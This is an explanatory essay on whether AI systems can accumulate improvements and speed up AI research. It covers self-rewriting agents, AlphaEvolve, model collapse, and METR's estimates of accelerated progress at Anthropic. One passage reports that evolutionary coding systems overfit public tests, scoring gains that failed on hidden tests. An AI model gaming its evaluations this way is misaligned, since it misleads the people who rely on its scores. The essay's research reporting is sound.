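The interviewer wondered whether a simple loop could fix this. A process could watch the AI work, take notes and start another training run every few days. Knowledge would then move from the notes into the weights, as it moves from one generation's books into the next generation's brains.

A commenter on Byrnes's work described a larger version, in which a million copies of one model each gather a week of experience and the developer uses it to train the next model a month later. Each copy would learn only briefly, but humans also accumulate knowledge across generations despite their short lives. If this worked, an AI generation would take months, and each new model would learn from the experience of a million copies.

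Developers already pass on some of what one model learns to the next. Besides code and training methods, they carry over synthetic data, which is training material that models write. They also use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Both let a new model learn much of what the old one could do, even if its weights begin as random numbers. Pope compares human culture to distillation, since each generation prepares better training data for the next.

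Distillation copies what the older model could already do. For the next model to gain from experience, the training data must also contain what the older model discovered during use, and something must separate the discoveries from the mistakes. Byrnes doubts that a language model could do this by itself for long. He thinks it would make some errors, train on them, become confident in them and use them to produce more, getting "dumber and dumber", as in the bottom row of the table.

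The commenters replied that nobody would train on raw output. People turn laboratory notebooks into papers, papers into reviews and reviews into textbooks, running experiments and asking others to check the results along the way, and AI systems could do the same. This seems a good answer where experiments or users can expose errors reasonably soon, but a weaker one where a mistake may take years to show up.

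Better training methods could help the weights absorb new knowledge without losing the old. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can reduce forgetting, but that it needs an explicit score, which is often unavailable. The paper proposes self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a model that has only learned to imitate people can't reproduce months of a person's learning inside its context, however long the context is. He says the lasting learning would come from the loop that gathers data and changes the weights, and he leaves open whether such a loop will work.

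Pope's claim of no great waste therefore holds better for AI training than for AI use. Models in use work on a vast number of problems, and most of what happens in those sessions never reaches any model's weights. Nobody knows how large this overhang is. Saving the sessions would add little if most of them merely apply what the model already knew, but if many contain discoveries that the next model couldn't easily make again, a reliable way to find and keep those discoveries could speed up progress considerably.

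### What the proofs of 2026 add

When Byrnes set out his three ingredients in January 2025, he said that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

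The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted only of Lean source code, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that humans had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid. Alpöge and a colleague had also strengthened a solution that OpenAI had released in September to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids.

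The success fits Byrnes's earlier claim that AI could in theory keep getting better at proofs with Lean as a judge, since Lean doesn't get tired or fall for a persuasive argument. In terms of the table, Lean accepts no wrong proofs. A model that finds a valid proof once in a million attempts can therefore use Lean to identify that proof and keep it.

But Lean checks only whether a statement follows, not whether it is worth proving on the way to the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing useful statements took judgement, and a search that collected true but useless results would never have reached a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So at least some of the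 judgement came from the model, though the case doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the whole route alone.

The proof also makes it less clear how much a model has to store in its weights. Even at ten tokens (the word fragments that models read) per line, 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens. That is far more than a model can consider at once, so the argument must have accumulated mostly outside the context window, in files. Lean makes this safe, because a later step can rely on an earlier result without anyone rereading its proof.

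This weakens one of the arguments Byrnes gave in the interview. He cited research in which reinforcement learning on checkable problems seldom taught a model anything it couldn't already do within a thousand tries, though he wasn't sure how far to trust studies from outside the AI companies. Picking the best of 1,000 tries is worth about 10 bits of optimization, which is tiny compared with what a model gains in its main training. But small gains add up if the system keeps them. A search that gains 10 bits on each of a thousand intermediate results, and saves every one, gains 10,000 bits. The program that found METHINKS IT IS A WEASEL also succeeded by keeping small gains, though it had exact feedback on which letters brought it closer to the target.

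It is less clear how much people will gain from the result. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. Mathematicians normally learn methods from a great proof and use them elsewhere. If they can't learn any from this one, they will gain the theorem but few new ideas. Other AI systems can still build on the code, so AI systems could accumulate mathematical knowledge faster than people can follow it.

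None of this shows how well AI would accumulate knowledge in a field without a reliable way to check results. A better test of Byrnes's claim would be whether AI systems could develop a new theory in economics or biology over many months, correcting their own mistakes, and have later evidence confirm it. Results in AI research are easier to check than in those fields but harder than in mathematics. A training run shows whether a new idea raised a model's score, but a large run can take months, and the score may not measure the ability that matters.

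## What happens when AI systems are built to accumulate improvements?

Several research teams have built AI systems that inherit something from their predecessors, such as code, notes or the chance to watch an older system at work. Inheritance usually helps a great deal. But most of these experiments are short, and nearly all the recent ones change only the software around a language model or the solutions it produces. The model itself stays fixed, which makes it what Yudkowsky calls a protected level.

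### Watching the previous generation

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) imitated cultural accumulation with small neural networks that learn by trial and error. The networks had to guess a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see.

In one version, a generation was a complete training run. Each new network started from random weights and trained alongside the best performer of the previous generation. It could observe the older network's behavior but not read its weights. The older network was always present at the start of training, then appeared less and less often, and was absent by the end.

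The researchers compared these networks with a single network trained for as long as all the generations together. On the digit task, one round of inheritance was enough to beat a network with five generations' worth of training. On the route task, beating the single network took two generations, and later generations added less.

Some of this gain probably came from starting fresh, because a network that trains for a long time can get stuck in what it learned first. A network with no ancestors to watch also improved when the researchers reset its last two layers during training. Combining resets with inheritance worked better than either alone.

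In a second version, the weights stayed fixed, and each generation passed on only what it had worked out about one new puzzle. The researchers had first taught these networks to learn from others by training them alongside an expert that knew the answers but sometimes made mistakes. Networks accumulated less when their expert was too accurate, apparently because they came to rely on copying. The people in the dot experiment had a similar problem when nearly everyone followed the majority.

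The learning algorithm never changed in either version. Later generations were better at the puzzles, but they had no better way of learning.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The harness around an AI agent's language model is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can also edit its own harness.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an AI system built to accumulate improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests its changes on programming tasks.

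The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain about a third smaller.

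Zhang and colleagues also removed each of the system's two main features in turn. In the first test, the original agent wrote every modification, so better agents did not lead to better modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive, and each new working agent replaced the last. This version made very little progress on SWE-bench. The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on its current best agent would have dropped that line.

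The first comparison is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's view that improving the improver matters. However, the underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the SWE-bench run, and people wrote the rules for choosing parents. A single run took about two weeks, and the researchers didn't know whether a longer one would have kept improving.

The improvements carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. A harness can therefore preserve gains from one model to the next, even if the new model is trained from scratch.

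Other teams have built similar systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several, including one that raised its score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks from 17 to 53 percent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strongest. It uses Qwen3.6, a fairly small open-weight model that again stays fixed. In 24 rewrites and 200 evaluations, the system raised its score from 68.3 to 78.3 percent on SWE-bench and from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that favours agents whose descendants do well, reached 73.3 percent on SWE-bench and 77.9 percent on Polyglot with the same budget.

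Each score comes from about 60 tasks, so the SWE-bench gain is six tasks, and the two systems are three tasks apart. The Polyglot gain is far too large to be luck, but it leaves only about four tasks unsolved, so the benchmark could hardly show further progress.

Liu and colleagues then tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The original agent solved 16.7 percent of the tasks, and the Mendel agent solved 26.7 percent. The Huxley agent, which had improved greatly on Polyglot, solved 13.3 percent, slightly fewer than the original.

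### Can a system inherit a better way to improve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the coincidence that editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't have this effect. The system also can't alter the human-written step that turns test results into instructions for the next change.

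In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Their agents had to predict which papers a conference would accept and write the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new tasks from five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
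| Improver never changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent's score of zero in paper review is misleading because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted version is also small enough to be due to chance. In programming, where the original system's hand-written step fitted the task, the new system did about as well as the old one. An editable improver thus replaced some human work, but these results don't show that it beats a good improver designed by people.

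Another experiment tested more directly whether the improvers had become better. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on papers and robots, stopped them from changing, and had them improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the agents that the original improver produced had a median score of 0, while agents from the evolved systems reached 0.63. Systems that inherited only the improver reached 0.62, and those that inherited only the agent that did the tasks reached 0.10.

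So the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. For example, it had written itself a program that tracked scores across generations and showed which changes had helped.

The advantage mostly disappeared in a longer test where the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the systems that started with evolved improvers scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Inheritance had given the first group a head start, but there was no sign that it made their lead grow. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. They also kept the language model, the tests and the main rules for choosing parents fixed.

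### Searching for better programs

An AI system can also accumulate improvements in something other than itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program that solves some problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model receives some of the better programs found so far and "mutates" them, and a scoring program, usually supplied by the user, tests the results. A database keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

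Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, also reports better methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) of 14 different sizes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. To find these methods, the system made 15 changes to its search program, each building on earlier ones.

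For many problems, each new search program started from the best solution its predecessor found. Early programs made large gains from a poor starting point, and later ones specialised in fine-tuning. One record lowered a mathematical bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. When a problem has a best possible answer, gains have to shrink as the search gets close to it.

AlphaEvolve also slightly sped up the training of the models it runs on. It made one important routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. The loop does reach the protected level here, but AlphaEvolve has to find a new bottleneck on each pass.

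People were still involved in other ways. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. But others could copy the method fairly quickly. By October 2025, *CodeEvolve* (2025) had described an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

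A better final score doesn't show what such a search has accumulated. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the full history of 121 runs with four systems that work similarly. Each run consisted of 100 rounds on either a mathematical problem or a programming contest.

The usual pattern has been called "jackpot-then-flat". In the median contest run, the best program appeared about halfway through, and no later round improved on it. In mathematics, it appeared about three quarters of the way through. Most rounds led to dead ends. The final program was typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests.

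About 30 percent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The systems keep old programs, but evidently they often fail to keep the knowledge that an idea has already been tried and dropped. Many edits only adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score.

Some of the gains were also specific to the test. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on the organisers' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems, adapting to the public test in ways that didn't carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private test, while another lost 1,610 although its public score had risen. One defence is to hide part of the test from the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a program that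 keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

### Passing on notes and experience

Human cultures pass on explanations and warnings as well as finished tools, and some newer AI systems do something similar. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which two parent agents pool their code changes, work logs and test results in each round. Each agent then studies the pool before deciding what to change.

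Tests of the Mendel system measured how much sharing helps. The system can show an agent that failed at a task how an agent from another line of descent approached it. The failing agent looks for a habit worth adopting and writes its own version instead of copying the other's code. Without this exchange, the final Polyglot score fell from 93.2 to 74.6 percent. Oddly, that is slightly below the 77.9 percent scored by the Huxley system, which lacks both this method and the Mendel system's other new one. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, but the 19-point drop amounts to about eleven tasks.

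Notes can also help a system recover from its mistakes. Without being told to keep such notes, one of the hyperagents recorded that its accuracy in reviewing papers had fallen from 61 to 52 percent because a recent change had overcorrected, and that it was now accepting 94 percent of papers. It then rewrote the instructions to fix this.

*Dream-RSI* (2026) describes a system that reuses the records of whole searches. After exploring a problem, the system replays its past attempts to compare search strategies, which takes far fewer resources than running new experiments. It then uses the strategy that did best for its next real search. This could greatly shorten each round of improvement. But a replay contains only what earlier searches tried, so the system still needs real experiments to learn about anything new.

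### When each generation gets worse

The experiments so far had a test that could reject bad changes. Without such a test, quality can degrade when each model trains on text or images that the previous one produced, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) cites several studies from 2024 that found this, including one by Shumailov and colleagues.

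One cause is that rare information gets lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a model writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns only from those. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the sentences contains the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is about an 84 percent chance that the fact will be gone after ten rounds. Larger samples slow the loss, much as larger populations preserve difficult skills in Henrich's model of Tasmania. Real models also add errors, which their successors learn.

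*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that model collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and that it typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data. The most obvious remedy, adding synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing it, reduces the problem.

It is less clear how much real data is enough. If every round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, the real share falls to about 9 percent after ten rounds. Some results in the review depend on keeping that share high, which is stricter than never discarding real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) also cites a study in which collapse persisted even when developers mixed real and synthetic data.

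Filtering is another remedy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses a simple statistical model in which a verifier removes bad synthetic examples before each round of retraining. Retraining can then improve the model, depending on the number of examples and the verifier's bias and selectivity. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a good judge raised accuracy in every round and a bad one lowered it.

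*ForTIFAI* (2025) instead changes the training so that models ignore words they already predict with high confidence, since these are more likely to be artefacts of machine-written text. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began, so the method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

These remedies work best for developers who know where their data comes from. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that existing ways to prevent collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels that separate good examples from bad. It also cites studies in which self-improvement during later training reached a limit or reversed.

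Model collapse happens when AI systems learn from one another with low fidelity and nothing corrects the errors, so it isn't a general barrier to such learning. In the successful experiments, people supplied a test to correct the errors, so Byrnes's second ingredient, selecting the good ideas, came largely from outside the AI.

### Why short runs reveal little

Most of the eighty or a hundred rounds produce side branches. If the final program is six steps from the first, its line of descent has accumulated improvements only six times. As in the leaky-stock model, growth that will level off looks much like growth that won't over so few generations, and the two would be hard to distinguish on a noisy benchmark with 60 tasks.

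The scores also make it hard to say whether progress is speeding up. On Polyglot, the Mendel system's success rate rose by a factor of 1.8, while its failure rate fell by a factor of seven. Neither number is the natural measure of capability. A system's score on a fixed test must also rise more slowly as it approaches 100 percent, even if its underlying ability is growing at an increasing rate.

Many of the starting agents were deliberately simple, which left easy improvements to find. Enabling a harness to view part of a file, or to try a task several times and choose the best attempt, is a big advance. Few further changes may help a given model as much. The Darwin team acknowledges that the underlying model limits its system, and suggests letting a future version rewrite its own training program.

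So levelling off in these experiments isn't good evidence that an AI able to retrain itself would level off. A rise from 20 to 50 percent also isn't evidence that gains would continue for thousands of rounds. Human culture kept finding new problems and new natural effects to exploit, whereas these systems worked on tasks that people had chosen in advance.

The hyperagent experiment compared an original improver with evolved ones, which can show that improvers got better but not whether the rate of improvement increased. For a better test of acceleration, researchers could extend the experiment by saving the improver after, say, 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds. They could then give each version the same starting agent and computing budget, and measure how much it achieves on new tasks where scores have plenty of room to rise. If the gap between successive improvers kept widening on several reasonable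 measures, the system's ability to improve itself would be growing at an increasing rate. To test Yudkowsky's sixth premise fully, the system would also have to be able to change its underlying model.

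## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to sustain an explosion?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and track down bugs for the companies building their successors. This is the closest anything has come so far to the loop in Yudkowsky's sixth premise, in which the searcher improves itself. Whether the loop can sustain an explosion depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better software speeds up research by supplying more AI labour, but each advance leaves harder problems to solve, which slows further progress.

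### The condition for runaway growth

In the research equation from earlier, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency, A, then doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. But further improvements are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, in which case the feedback exponent, φ = 1 + λ − β, is also above 1.

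The table shows one case on each side of that line and one on it. In all three, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | β | φ | Tenth doubling | Twentieth doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15 months | 43 months | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 months | 1.6 months | 3.7 years |

At r = 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11 percent longer than the last, and at r = 1.2 it takes 7 percent less time. Over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, the two cases differ less than one might expect from the words "fizzle" and "explosion".

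The starting pace can matter more than r. If automated researchers achieved the first doubling in three weeks instead of six months, software with r = 0.8 would still improve a thousandfold in about a year. People living through that year would call it an explosion, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the two effects must be cancelling out, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. So we can estimate r by counting how many times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

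In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled once a year over the same period, then r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort, would be 1.5. The uncertainty in the efficiency estimate alone gives a range for r of 0.86 to 2.4. Effort is even harder to measure, because it could mean researchers, papers or money.

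Epoch AI also estimated r for particular kinds of software, getting about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such evidence for Forethought in 2025 and concluded that it favors r above 1 but doesn't settle the question. Later that year, Davidson and a colleague used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r at the time when AI takes over the research, with a median of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the resulting feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

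A range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 is consistent both with progress that soon slows and with doublings that each take much less time than the last. The range also comes from a period when the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. Suppose software efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever both doubled, and each contributed half of that gain. If AI then multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, r falls to 0.7, and the data that seemed to imply acceleration would imply a slowdown.

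### More researchers, the same chips

A researcher with an idea for training a better model usually has to test it, and tests use scarce chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how total research effort changes when labour multiplies but the supply of chips stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

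| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, that ceiling is twice the original effort.

The top and bottom rows come close to the two estimates that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu published in 2025. They used data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the mix of researchers and computing changed with their prices. A company that buys much more of whichever gets cheaper can evidently replace one with the other. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured research computing in the ordinary way, and at −0.10 when they measured it by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the leading models. A negative value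 makes no economic sense here, so the natural reading of the second estimate is that σ is about zero.

Both versions describe the same decade, in which calculations got much cheaper and companies bought far more of them per researcher. That makes it look as if computing can easily substitute for researchers. But the leading models also grew enormously. If a company has a hundred times as much computing per researcher and its models take a hundred times as much to train, each researcher can run no more full-size experiments than before. The price of a full-size experiment changed a great deal relative to wages, but the number per researcher hardly changed, which suggests that researchers can't easily do without these experiments.

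The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Developers can predict some properties of a large model from small ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one. More efficient software doesn't remove this problem, because it makes each full-size experiment produce a better model without providing more chips to run such experiments. Four companies over ten years are too small a sample to choose between the two versions with much confidence.

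### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than the model. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

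Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

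Equal steps in human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Steady doublings of the horizon can't by themselves show whether AI's underlying ability is accelerating, for the same reason that Elo ratings couldn't show this for chess programs.

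Work inside AI companies looks harder than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes data OpenAI published on jobs its own researchers gave to AI agents. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

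The horizon is much shorter when agents must be more reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the real tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about 12 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' curves imply.

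Naam discusses the reply that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If a quarter of the jobs researchers hand over are impossible, because the request is confused or the idea doesn't work, then no agent can succeed at 80 percent of them. Another reply is that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to take "27 hours" to mean that AI can do three days of a researcher's job.

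### More code is not the same as more research

AI writes a great deal of code, and the amount is easy to count. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that a jump in code output doesn't imply an equal jump in research, though he says colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

If a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting results, making coding instantaneous would let her do at most twice as much research. If research needs code in fixed proportion, her useful code would also at most double. If her code output rises eightfold instead, most of the extra must be going into work that wasn't worth the effort before. She may be testing more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before, which has some value but isn't eight times as much progress.

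OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and its median researcher was spending over $600 a day on agents at public prices. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company warns that its computing supply had also grown, and that research as a whole is probably speeding up less than these counts suggest.

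In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing and more investment by the organisation.

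At the end of November, however, the chief of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks.

The two statements can both be true, because a developer can release models more often without improving them faster. AI help may also be part of what keeps the rate of improvement steady, since ideas get harder to find and a constant pace takes ever more effort. In that case AI could be doing a large share of the work without the index rising any faster. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the October finding remains the best public evidence against a general speed-up.

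### A doubled pace at one company

The evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

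When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have only one graph and the judgement of people who have seen more of the evidence.

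The graph can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it several times and suggested a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump caused by a bigger model wouldn't be a sign of feedback, though the faster progress afterwards might be.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same document it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic uses a factor of two as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already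 have crossed the threshold.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, uses METR's numbers to estimate AI's own contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. Crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling in proportional terms gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

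They now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Simply extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027, even if progress gets no faster than now. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median date among those was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

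That last method needs some caution because, if a model gave the observed result a probability of a few percent, the simulations that match it are unusual ones and may be right about November for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the miss highly preliminary. Their forecast also relies more on METR's report than on any other single source, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's findings.

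### What it takes to double the pace

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic study.

1. A model's capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing for training. If algorithms used to supply half the growth and computing keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If they supplied two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
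2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after some months the same pace needs even more labour. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which is far more useful than hiring nine colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The similarity between the two figures is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because Cotra's answer depends heavily on step 2 and people judge their own productivity poorly.

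If the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's result can't be quite right, because with σ at zero, faster researchers would have achieved nothing without more chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The doubling doesn't make chips unimportant, since on Cotra's figures ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress.

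### Improvement without the world

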